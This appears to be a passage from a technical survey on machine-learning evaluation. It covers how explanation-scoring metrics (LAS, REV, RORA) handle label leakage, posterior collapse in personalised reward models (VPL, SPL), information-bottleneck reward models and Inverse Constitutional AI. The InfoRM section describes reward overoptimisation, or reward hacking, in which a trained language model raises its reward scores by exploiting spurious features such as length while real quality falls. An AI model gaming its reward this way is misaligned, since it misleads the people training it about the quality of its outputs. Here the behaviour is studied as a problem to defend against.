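Three of the researchers also acted as the observer on 600 examples. They could infer the answer from the explanation alone in 428 cases, and T5-Base missed 87 of those, so the automatic indicator understates leakage. Crowdworkers rated explanations on a five-point scale, but their ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, although the difference was only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. Asking people which explanations they like is therefore a poor safeguard against leakage.

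The same study tried training against leakage. The generator gained when the observer predicted the answer from question and explanation together, and lost when the observer predicted it from the explanation alone:

$$\alpha \log p(a \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\log p(a \mid e)$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.8 or 0.9. For one generator on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75% and LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1. With this training method, only one of the four changes in LAS across generators and datasets was statistically significant.

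### When nearly every explanation leaks

LAS needs a reasonable number of explanations in both groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, since $n_0$ is zero, and can be misleadingly high if all but one do. Suppose that 99 of 100 explanations state the answer and that the observer again gets 70 right unaided. The leaking group gains about 0.3. If the one remaining explanation corrects a wrong guess, its group gains 1 and LAS is 65 points. If it changes nothing, LAS is 15 points, nearly the same as in the table of invented figures above. If it misleads the observer, LAS is −35 points, 100 points lower than if it corrects a wrong guess.

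This is a practical problem. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. Explanations can also leak the label without naming it. In e-SNLI, sentences of the form "A is a B" usually accompany entailment, and "A is not a B" usually accompanies contradiction. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) tested LAS on a version of e-SNLI with images as premises. It compared a generator that received the image, the hypothesis and the label with one that received only the label. The label-only generator scored higher on LAS, at 0.068 against 0.047, even though its explanations could not depend on the image or the hypothesis.

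Sia and colleagues' own test rewrites the hypothesis according to the explanation and checks whether the model's prediction matches what the explanation implies, without showing the explanation to an observer. If the explanation for "the dog is barking at the girl" is that a dog is an animal, the model should also accept "the animal is barking at the girl". The full generator scored much higher on this test (0.126 against −0.245). But the test depends on turning explanations into simple logical relations, and they applied it only to this kind of task.

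Pruthi and colleagues proposed a more general solution: give a student model the explanations during training and withhold them at test time. The student learns to imitate a teacher model's classifications of film reviews, with words highlighted as the teacher's reasons, then predicts the teacher's answers on new reviews without highlights. To test for cheating, they used highlights that encoded only the answer, marking the first tenth of the review if it was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student that saw these highlights at test time could predict the answers perfectly. With 1,000 training reviews, a student that saw them only in training reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for a student given no explanations and 93.9% for one given highlights from the teacher's attention weights. The answer-only highlights did help one smaller student, but random highlights helped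 it almost as much. The test measures the value of a whole set of explanations, so it can't identify which individual ones are empty.

### Comparing with an explanation that adds nothing

An explanation can add nothing even if it doesn't simply repeat the answer. For example, if the question is "Where would you put a car near your house?" and the answer is "driveway", the sentence "You would put a car in the driveway near your house" combines the two without giving a reason. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) call such a sentence a vacuous rationale, and their score measures how much an explanation adds to this baseline.

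The theory behind the score is a variant of mutual information called $\mathcal{V}$-information. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader who can extract everything a text reveals. $\mathcal{V}$-information counts only what models of a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can learn to use. Chen and colleagues trained two such models, both versions of T5-Large. The model $g'$ predicts the answer from the vacuous sentence $b$, and $g$ predicts it from $b$ together with the explanation. For one example,

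$$\text{REV} = \log g(a \mid e, b) - \log g'(a \mid b)$$

If $g'$ gives "driveway" a probability of 0.6 and $g$ gives it 0.9 (invented figures), REV is 0.41. An explanation that only repeats $b$ should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

The human explanations in ECQA, another collection for CommonsenseQA, averaged 0.79. Explanations from models that chose their own answers averaged 0.58 when the answer came first and 0.56 when the explanation came first. LAS and plain simulatability gave the vacuous sentences high scores, but REV gave them low ones. Human explanations in e-SNLI averaged only 0.08, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stock phrases such as "A implies B".

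REV still gives some credit for mentioning the answer. Chen and colleagues took 250 knowledge-base sentences that contained the right answer but had little to do with the question. Their average REV score was 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions. For the driveway question, the sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, and the human explanation scored 0.48. REV does not measure truth, and an explanation can score high by supporting a wrong answer.

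The baseline is also a problem when it already reveals the answer. In the driveway example, the evaluator still has to work out which part of the sentence is the answer. With a yes-or-no question, the statement usually reveals whether the answer was yes, leaving almost no uncertainty for a good explanation to remove. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and also points out that REV's evaluators receive the question only through $b$, so an explanation that just repeated the question scored 0.436.

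### Training an evaluator to disregard the leak

RORA goes back to the plain question as its baseline and tries to remove the leaking part of each explanation. It works in three steps.

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from explanations alone. An attribution method measures how much each word contributes to its predictions, on average over the dataset, and the words above a threshold count as leaking. The model is deliberately weak, on the assumption that it can learn shortcuts but not reasoning.
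2. A second model rewrites only those words, producing one version of the explanation for each possible answer. The question, the correct answer and the rest of the explanation stay the same.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions together. A penalty pushes it towards predictions that are equally suitable for every version. A phrase like "the answer is True" becomes useless, because it changes between versions while the correct answer doesn't.

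RORA's score is the evaluator's log-probability for the correct answer minus the log-probability from a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues found that with the simpler method of deleting the leaking words, models learn to infer the missing words from the gaps. For instance, a blank beside an auxiliary verb often means that a "not" was deleted.

They tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human explanation lists facts such as "People can ride horses". They then built three variants of the explanations that leak the answer and scored all four sets with evaluators of the same size. The metrics use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

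| Metric | Human facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulatability | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only the full RORA score ranks the facts above both empty sets and barely changes when the answer follows them. LAS is undefined in two columns for the reason Pruthi and colleagues gave. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters, with GPT-4 first. Its correlation with ratings of individual explanations was modest, at 0.36, though REV's was only 0.05.

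RORA needs tuning. In a variant with a larger evaluator, a restatement of the question and answer still got a clearly positive score when the threshold was loose, and an overly strong penalty pushed every score towards zero. Like REV, RORA doesn't check whether the explanation is true.

### Good reasons that imply their conclusion

Hase and colleagues say explicitly that leakage does not make an explanation bad, and that what matters is the content it adds. In one of their examples, the premise is about a girl in a wool hat, the hypothesis is about a boy running into a wall, and the explanation is "A girl is not a boy". Anyone can guess "contradiction" from that sentence alone, but it also gives the right reason. An argument that supports its conclusion well will often let a reader infer the conclusion. An explanation can also be unhelpful without leaking the answer. The full text of one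 human explanation for why people buy more in an "economic boom" is "being able to use", which made the observer's prediction worse.

This argument counts against any metric that subtracts whatever predicts the answer. The argument applies to RORA's first step, because a weak model will pick up "not" in e-SNLI whether the word belongs to a stock phrase or to the actual reason. The assumption that weak models find only shortcuts is more plausible on StrategyQA, where answering requires combining several facts.

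For preference data, the argument is a better defense of critiques than of criteria. A critique such as "Response B recommends bleach, which destroys wool" evaluates two particular answers, so it naturally reveals the winner. A criterion only has to state what a good answer needs, so there is no comparable reason for it to reveal the winner.

### Running the tests on preference pairs

The explanation-only predictor receives a criterion $z$ without the responses and predicts whether the label is A or B. The rubric-only classifiers of 2026 follow the same design. The result is meaningful only if the order of the responses is random, since the predictor can otherwise score well just by learning which position usually wins. Even data that is balanced overall can mislead if one source dataset puts the winner first and another puts it second. A criterion about Python code may then predict the label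 merely because it reveals which dataset the pair came from.

Randomisation therefore has to happen separately for each pair, before the generator writes the criterion. If the generator sees the preferred response as A and writes "Response A is the better answer", and the responses are shuffled afterwards, the criterion points to the wrong response half the time. The predictor then detects no leak, even though the generator copied the label.

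Binary labels also make LAS's sorting rule unreliable. A predictor with no information is right half the time, so the rule puts about half of all leak-free criteria in the leaking group by chance. Comparing accuracy over many pairs with 50% measures leakage better than classifying any single criterion.

The invented example of 100 wool-jumper-style prompts shows how LAS would score each kind of criterion. The criteria that named the winner all leak, so their LAS is undefined. The real standards raised the judge's accuracy on the source pairs from 70 to 83. They contain no information about order, so they split by chance into two similar groups that each gain about 13 points, and their LAS is about 13. The criteria that copied a detail, such as the folded tea towel, raised accuracy to 96. They also contain no information about order, so their LAS is about 26, twice that of the real standards.

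The predictor misses copied details because it receives only $z$ and can't check which response mentions a towel. RORA would miss them for the same reason. Across the dataset, the word "towel" goes with A as often as with B, so the small model would not flag it. A predictor that also received the responses would catch the towel, but it would then be a judge, and it would also count every useful standard as a leak.

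REV's baseline doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, because the vacuous statement would be "Response A is better than Response B", which already gives the label and leaves a criterion nothing to add. A generic criterion makes a better baseline. "Be clear and helpful" scored 71 on the source pairs. The real standards added 12 correct verdicts to that and the copied details added 25, so this comparison exposes generic criteria but still rewards copied details. Pruthi and colleagues judge an explanation by its effect on cases it was not written for, and that method does carry over. On the held-out pairs, the copied details lost nearly all of their advantage, while the real standards kept most of theirs.

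## 2024 to 2026: User variables that personalised reward models ignored

Two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong. If one wants the gentlest treatment for a jumper and the other wants the quickest, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't fit both preferences. Personalised reward models therefore infer a latent criterion for each user, usually a vector, from a few of that user's earlier choices. But when two researchers retrained the best-known model of this kind, its scores often didn't depend on the vector.

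### A vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, adapted the VAE to preference pairs. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the encoder receives a set $C_h$ of pairs that user $h$ has labelled and returns a Gaussian distribution over a vector $z$. The decoder is a reward model whose score depends on $z$ as well as on the prompt and response. Training maximises

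$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_h)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users and their pairs. Here $y_w$ is the response the user preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and the prior $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. This is the ELBO with a weight $\beta$ on the KL term and a user's choices in place of a sentence.

In the language experiments, a pretrained LLM turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a vector that summarises the text. A small network combines the two embeddings of each labelled pair, and an attention layer merges the pairs into $z$. The reward network receives $z$ and the embedding of the response it scores.

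Large datasets of real users with conflicting preferences did not exist, so Poddar and colleagues simulated users. Their Pets dataset has two users who both rank birds first and rabbits last but disagree about dogs and cats. UltraFeedback-P uses responses that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. A simulated user of the honesty type always prefers the response with the higher honesty score. One version has two types, helpfulness and honesty, and another has all four. The researchers removed pairs on which every type agreed.

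With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly for two user types and 61.5% for four, compared with 49.8% and 53.5% for a Bradley-Terry model with no user variable. In a single run with Llama 2 7B on two types, the gap was wider, at 76.4% against 47.2%. The filtering should produce a baseline near 50%, because if two equally common types always disagree, a prediction that ignores the user's type is correct for only one of them.

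Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the labels in $C_h$ at test time. VPL still outperformed the other models with a quarter of the labels flipped, but with half flipped it did no better than the model with no user variable. Flipping half the labels makes them random, so, as in the shuffling test for written criteria, the fall in accuracy is good evidence that the reward model in these runs was using the vector.

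### Inferring from some pairs and predicting others

The vector can leak a label only if $C_h$ contains the pair the decoder must predict. Poddar and colleagues mostly avoid this. For Pets, they infer $z$ from one to four other prompts the same user answered. For UltraFeedback-P, they draw a few pairs from a fixed "survey" of 100 pairs (16 for Llama 2). The survey comes from the same dataset as the target pairs, so a target could also be in the survey unless the code excludes it, but this could affect only a small share of targets.

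Poddar and colleagues also matched each training target with four or eight different sets of answers from the same user, which makes it harder for the model to tie a target to one set. They found this essential on larger datasets. Because the survey is fixed, the encoder may still learn only to recognise answers to familiar questions. They name the dependence on a survey as a limitation and hope to infer preferences from ordinary conversation instead.

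*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which later found the collapse, defines the objective less safely. In both its formula and its algorithm, the encoder receives a set of up to eight pairs and the decoder predicts the labels of that same set. Since the encoder is told which response won each pair, it could store a fingerprint of every winner in $z$, and the decoder could then predict the labels by giving a high score to any response that matches.

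The KL penalty would hardly discourage the leak. Eight labels hold at most 5.5 nats, which adds less than 0.00002 to the loss at Kim and Kim's usual weight of $\beta = 3 \times 10^{-6}$. But a model that fully exploited the leak would predict nearly every label, and theirs were right only 57% to 64% of the time on UltraFeedback-P, so wholesale leakage did not happen. The code may use separate pairs to infer the user variable, since Kim and Kim list a survey of 16 pairs among their settings. Only a test on pairs outside the encoder's set could rule out a smaller leak.

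### Plots, noise and reversed labels

Kim and Kim retrained VPL with newer language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first plotted each user's vector in two dimensions and coloured the points by user type. On Pets the two types formed separate clusters, but on UltraFeedback-P all the users merged into one. Poddar and colleagues had published a similar plot for GPT-2 in which the types separated clearly. These plots are only suggestive, because reducing a vector of 1,024 numbers to two dimensions can hide a real difference.

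Their second test replaced the user's vector with random noise $\epsilon$ from the prior and measured how much the prediction suffered:

$$\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z) - \log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, \epsilon)$$

For VPL, the difference stayed negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first but soon drifted to zero, their values under the prior. The difference persisted in models that had not collapsed. However, a positive difference doesn't prove that the vector differs between users, because the decoder could depend on a vector that is the same for everyone. Exchanging vectors between users of different types would be a stricter test.

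Kim and Kim used a swap test to examine the encoder directly. During training on Pets, they exchanged the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's labelled pairs and encoded this fictitious opposite user. With the 8B model, the two users' encodings became identical, so the labels no longer affected $z$. With the 3B model, the means started out similar, moved apart and settled at opposite signs, $\mu_{\text{swap}} \approx -\mu$, while the log-variances stayed the same.

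The 8B model's score on Pets is hard to explain if the model fully collapsed. It scored 75.3%, against 60.7% for the same language model with no user variable. Kim and Kim give two different KL weights for Pets, so the scored runs may have used a different weight from the run in the swap test. The baseline may also have been poorly trained.

The swap test can detect what a count of active units misses. In the invented example below, users 1 and 2 have opposite preferences and answered different survey questions.

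| Invented means of one latent dimension | User 1 | User 1, labels reversed | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension records the preference | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Dimension records which questions were asked | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Collapsed dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One dimension records the preference and another records the questions. Both count as active because their means differ between users 1 and 2, but reversing the labels changes only the preference dimension.

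### Building the reversal into the encoder

Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), Kim and Kim's remedy, turns this pattern into a training target. It has three parts, of which the first is a mirroring loss. With $\mu$ for the vector of means and $\ell$ for the vector of log-variances,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

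where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first term is 1 if the two means point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The second term, with a weight of $\eta = 0.1$, keeps the log-variances aligned. Training minimises the negative ELBO plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$, usually with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

This loss depends only on direction. Means of 0.001 and −0.001 satisfy it perfectly, although with a standard deviation of 1 they would carry almost no information. The loss also does not constrain the decoder, which can still ignore a perfectly mirrored vector.

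The second part gives the encoder a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian. It builds on the inverse autoregressive flow, which Kingma and colleagues had introduced in the same paper as free bits. A flow starts from a Gaussian draw $z_0$ and passes it through a few steps, each of which shifts and rescales the vector. The size of the change in each dimension depends on the earlier dimensions and on an extra encoder output $c$. Kim and Kim compute $c$ for the real labels and again for the reversed ones, then split it:

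$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

If $c = (3, 1)$ and $c_{\text{swap}} = (-1, 1)$, then $c_d = (2, 0)$ and $c_s = (1, 1)$. Reversing the labels turns $c_d$ into $(-2, 0)$ and leaves $c_s$ alone. Anything in $c$ that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out of $c_d$. Each step of the flow then uses one half for the shift and the other for the scale:

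$$z_k = \mu_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + \sigma_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. Kim and Kim prove that this split lowers an upper bound on how far the final vectors depart from mirror symmetry, compared with an ordinary flow under the same assumptions. A lower bound on the worst case doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice, so the ablations matter more than the proof.

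The third part, adaptive conditioning, changes how the decoder uses $z$. VPL appends $z$ to the response embedding $e$, whereas SPL computes a scale $\gamma(z)$ and a shift $b(z)$ from it and applies them to the embedding:

$$e' = \gamma(z) \odot e + b(z)$$

The user's vector can now amplify or suppress individual features of a response. According to Kim and Kim, the decoder also learns to reduce the influence of an uncertain vector, although the formula doesn't require this. The three parts together added less than 2% to training time.

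### Active vectors that barely help

The table gives accuracy on UltraFeedback-P, with the percentage of active units in brackets. Kim and Kim set the variance threshold for an active unit at 0.005, half the usual value, and averaged results over three training runs for each setting.

| Language model and KL weight | Two types, VPL | Two types, SPL | Four types, VPL | Four types, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
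| 3B, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 62.0 (0) | 62.6 (73) | 56.9 (0) | 61.5 (77) |
| 3B, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 62.4 (88) | 63.3 (93) | 57.0 (0) | 61.6 (82) |
| 3B, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 62.3 (14) | 62.7 (70) | 57.0 (0) | 61.6 (77) |
| 8B, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 62.5 (0) | 63.6 (92) | 57.3 (0) | 61.9 (94) |
| 8B, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 62.7 (91) | 63.7 (97) | 57.1 (0) | 62.2 (96) |
| 8B, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 62.5 (91) | 63.4 (90) | 57.2 (0) | 62.5 (86) |

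With four user types, VPL had no active units at any KL weight, and it was only as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model with no user variable (57.1% for the 3B model and 57.4% for the 8B). SPL was four to five points more accurate. With about 12,000 evaluation samples, chance alone moves accuracy by roughly half a point, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The results for two types cast more doubt on active units as a sign that the user variable is useful. At the middle KL weight, about 90% of VPL's dimensions were active, yet it scored 62.4% and 62.7%, against 62.3% and 62.6% with no user variable. In the 8B model, accuracy was only 0.2 points higher with 91% of units active than with none. The encoder's output clearly varied from user to user, but the variation hardly helped to predict their choices. Perhaps it reflected which questions the users had answered. A swap test on these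 runs could have checked that, but Kim and Kim report one only for Pets.

Kim and Kim's other results for four types show the same gap between activity and usefulness. Removing the mirroring loss from the 3B version of SPL only reduced the share of active units from 82% to 79%, but cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. When they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, SPL still scored 61.4% with adaptive conditioning but 58.1% without it, although about 80% of units were active either way. With only two to four pairs per user, 31% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 56.9%, the same as with no user variable. SPL also lost most of its advantage, scoring 58.1%, which is a serious limit for a method that has to learn from what users are willing to label.

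Kim and Kim offer two explanations for the collapse. Compressing noisy, complicated preferences into a vector may give the decoder an unstable signal that it learns to ignore, or the decoder may already get enough information from the prompt and responses. The first explanation is more convincing for four types, because SPL's gains show that useful information about the user was available, so a decoder that didn't use it had not reached the best solution.

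The penalty for storing information can't be the main cause either. Raising accuracy from 57% to 62% would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats per pair, if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, while a vector that holds 10 nats would add only 0.00003 at the middle KL weight. With two types, VPL collapsed in both language models even at the smallest weight, where the penalty was lowest. This looks like a failure of optimisation, similar to the one He and colleagues found on Yelp. Kim and Kim used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients. This may explain how such a small penalty pulled the encoder to the prior when the prediction term gave it no steady signal.

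None of this contradicts the original results, because the experiments differ too much. The two-type baseline scored 50% in Poddar and colleagues' experiment and 62% in Kim and Kim's. If both types label the same pairs equally often, a user-blind model can reach 62% only when the types agree on at least about a quarter of the pairs, and on those pairs a user variable isn't needed. The language models and survey sizes also differ. The comparison between two and four types is imperfect too, because Poddar and colleagues' published code builds the two datasets with different options. Dong, Hu and colleagues complain in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that the field lacks standard methods for assessing personalised preference learning, and these two sets of figures illustrate the problem.

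### Are opposite users mirror images?

The mirroring loss generalises from what one successful model did on Pets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user who reverses every choice must have the opposite reward gap on every pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = z \cdot f(x,y)$, then changing $z$ to $-z$ achieves exactly that. But people also share some preferences, and a decoder is likely to learn those separately:

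$$r(x,y,z) = r_0(x,y) + z \cdot f(x,y)$$

Suppose the shared part $r_0$ favours a bleach-free answer by 1 and a user's own taste favours it by another 0.5, for a gap of 1.5. With the mirrored vector, the gap is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the supposedly opposite user still prefers the bleach-free answer. The reversed labels require a gap of −1.5. Kim and Kim's proof includes a term for this discrepancy, but it only assumes that the same limit applies to both kinds of flow and doesn't show that the discrepancy is small.

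The fictitious users are also unlike anyone in the data. Reversing either Pets user produces someone who ranks rabbits first and birds last. Reversing a user who values honesty produces someone who prefers the less honest answer, not someone who values helpfulness. But in Kim and Kim's algorithm the decoder never has to predict the fictitious users' choices, so it does no direct harm that they are unrealistic. The loss may help simply because it makes the encoder respond to the labels.

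Kim and Kim's ablations on four types give the loss mixed support. Removing it lowered the 3B model's accuracy by three points, but adding it to an 8B model that already had the split flow and adaptive conditioning raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.2%. When it was the only addition to VPL, the 8B version remained fully collapsed, while the 3B version had 46% of its units active and gained half a point of accuracy. The split flow had a more consistent effect, since replacing it with an ordinary flow lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in the 3B model and 1.7 in the 8B. Reversed labels therefore seem useful for training, whether or not opposite users have mirrored encodings.

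Other designs represent shared preferences explicitly. *CoPL* (Choi, 2025) balances shared and user-specific preferences with a mixture of small add-on networks, and reports better results on UltraFeedback-P than earlier personalised reward models.

### Latent weights, discrete codes and text summaries

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, infer latent variables from the text being judged instead of from a user's history. In their Variational Reward Model, one encoder reads the prompt and produces weights $w$ over objectives such as helpfulness and honesty. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and sum to one. A second encoder reads the prompt and a response and produces a Gaussian vector $z$ of semantic features. The reward depends on the text only through these two variables:

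$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(w, z_A) - r(w, z_B)\big)$$

Neither encoder receives the label, so neither variable can copy it. The features can't collapse unnoticed, because without them the decoder has no information about the responses and could only guess. But the weights could collapse if the decoder learned to apply the same standard to every prompt.

The model was more accurate than an ordinary reward model, scoring 92.4% against 89.0% on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback and 85.4% against 76.7% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench. To give the weights a meaning, Liu and colleagues trained them to match the preferred response's scores on each objective, although how well a response did on an objective may differ from how much the annotator cared about it. Removing this supervision barely changed the accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model can learn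 such factors without supervision, but the accuracy would also have barely changed if the decoder ignored $w$. The experiments in their main text include no test for collapse, such as exchanging the weights between prompts.

Their theoretical guarantee doesn't settle the matter either. It limits the error on new pairs to the training error plus a term of about $\sqrt{k/2}$ for a large dataset, where $k$ is the average KL per training pair in nats. At $k = 2$ this term is already about 1, so the limit is about 100% error or more, which makes it useless. The guarantee is strongest when the latent variables stay close to their priors, which is also when they carry the least information.

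*Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete latent variable, representing preferences by codes. Encoder collapse is easy to recognise in such a model because every input receives the same code or the code frequencies don't depend on the input. Codes that vary, like active units, may still be useless to the decoder.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes summaries of users' preferences. Kim and Kim cite this work as evidence that a single vector represents rich textual preferences poorly. They also cite Gong and colleagues, and state that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously reported posterior collapse in preference learning. Users can read and correct a summary, but the reward model may still ignore it. The simplest check is to shuffle the summaries between users.

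## 2024 to 2026: Compressing a preference dataset into a few principles

A written summary of one user's taste has to account for many choices in a few sentences. From 2024, researchers applied the same idea to whole datasets, trying to explain hundreds of labels with a handful of written principles. According to information bottleneck theory, it matters that many pairs share the same principles because the shortest explanation of one pair is its label, while a short list of principles can't encode a thousand labels.

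### Keeping only what predicts the label

An information bottleneck is a training objective that keeps what a latent variable reveals about a target while limiting what it carries about the input. If $u$ is everything the generator receives, $z$ is the criterion and $l$ is the label, the objective is

$$\max\; I(z;l) - \beta\, I(z;u)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each bit about the input. Neural networks make both quantities hard to compute, so training uses bounds. For any judge that predicts the label from $z$ with probability $p(l \mid z)$, and any fixed prior $p(z)$,

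$$I(z;l) \ge H(l) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(l \mid z)\big], \qquad I(z;u) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid u)\,\|\,p(z))\big]$$

The first bound holds because an imperfect predictor's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains. The second holds because, as in a VAE, the average KL penalty is at least as large as the information in the code. Since $H(l)$ is constant, training maximises

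$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(l \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid u)\,\|\,p(z))\big]$$

This is the VAE objective with a weight on the KL term, except that the decoder predicts a label instead of reproducing the input.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward model this way. An LLM takes the prompt and one response and outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, and a small network maps a sample from that distribution to a reward. The model is trained to score the preferred response higher, with a KL penalty on the codes for both responses.

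Miao and colleagues wanted to reduce reward overoptimisation, in which a language model raises its scores by exploiting features that merely accompany winning answers, such as length, while real quality falls. In a simulation, they used a larger reward model in place of human annotators and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of its preference pairs. As the language model trained, its scores from an ordinary reward model kept rising while its scores from the larger model fell. When the reward model included the bottleneck, both scores kept rising.

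The bottleneck also helped in experiments with human preference data. GPT-4 compared language models' answers to prompts about helpfulness, and preferred models trained with InfoRM in 54.5% of cases and those trained with an ordinary reward model in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. InfoRM had a smaller advantage over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On prompts from AlpacaFarm, a separate dataset, InfoRM and WARM were almost even (30.3% against 29.2%). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the same objective and again uses it against reward hacking, another name for overoptimisation.

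Label leakage and an unused code are not concerns in InfoRM. As in the Variational Reward Model, the encoder never receives the label, and the reward depends on the response only through the code. The bottleneck removes detail that does little to predict the labels, but it would keep a bias that predicts them well, such as annotators' strong preference for long answers.

### The shortest explanation of one pair

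The result is very different when the generator's input $u$ includes the label, as it often does for written criteria. Since $l$ is then part of $u$, a criterion can't carry more information about $l$ than about $u$. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$I(z;l) - \beta I(z;u) \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,I(z;l) \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,H(l)$$

Setting $z = l$ reaches this limit exactly, because the label carries $H(l)$ bits about itself and nothing else about the input. It is the smallest sufficient code, meaning the smallest that keeps all the information $u$ contains about the target. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help. If $\beta$ is above 1, the objective is negative for any criterion that carries any information about the label, so the best criterion is an empty one.

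Miao and colleagues state their objective in a slightly different form, which penalizes $I(u;z \mid l)$, the information $z$ carries about the input beyond the label. This is harmless for an encoder that never sees labels, but a generator that sees them could copy the label without incurring any penalty.

In the invented example of 100 prompts, the judge had 0.88 bits of uncertainty per pair without a criterion. A criterion that names the winner takes at most 1 bit and removes all of that uncertainty. "Safe for wool" takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits if the generator picks it from 1,000 equally likely criteria, and a real standard like this removed only 0.18 bits on a held-out pair. A bottleneck on single pairs therefore favours leakage, and tightening it only leads to criteria that carry no information.

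Now suppose that five principles have to serve 1,000 pairs and together give the judge the same gain of 0.18 bits per pair.

| Invented figures, in bits | Cost of the criterion | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair: the label | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 pair: one real standard | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 pairs: all the labels | 1,000 | 880 |
| 1,000 pairs: labels of the first 50 | 50 | 44 |
| 1,000 pairs: five real principles | 50 | 180 |

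The bits used to state shared principles count only once, so for 1,000 pairs the principles give the best value of the objective among these options for any $\beta$ between about 0.74 and 3.6. For a single pair, no value of $\beta$ makes the real standard the best choice. A hard limit on length also favors principles. With 50 bits, labels would correct about 15 of the judge's 1,000 verdicts, since the judge already had 35 of the 50 labeled pairs right, whereas principles would correct about 110. The benefit of the principles starts to outweigh their length at about 280 pairs.

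### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues posed the search for principles as a compression problem of this kind. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model gives feedback according to it. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts from the feedback and looks for the list. With $c$ for a constitution of at most $n$ principles, the aim is

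$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(\text{original labels},\ \text{verdicts of an LLM judge given } c\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Trying every possible list is out of the question, so the algorithm works in five steps.

1. Generate. An LLM receives one pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". By default it does this with two different prompts, to get a wider range of principles.
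2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each principle into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones.
3. Deduplicate. The algorithm keeps one random principle from each cluster.
4. Test. An LLM applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant".
5. Filter. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to recover the labels, and by default those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$, usually five.

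The generator receives the label in the first step, so principles that leak it can enter the pool. Testing them on other pairs removes most of them. If the order of responses is random, "Response A is the better answer" gets about as many wrong votes as right ones. The principle about the folded tea towel is relevant to only one pair, so it falls below the 10% threshold. But "Be clear and helpful" passes easily, because the LLM votes according to its own idea of clear and helpful, which is right 70 times out of 100 in the invented example. The filter compares right votes with wrong votes, but doesn't compare them with the verdicts of a judge that is given no principle.

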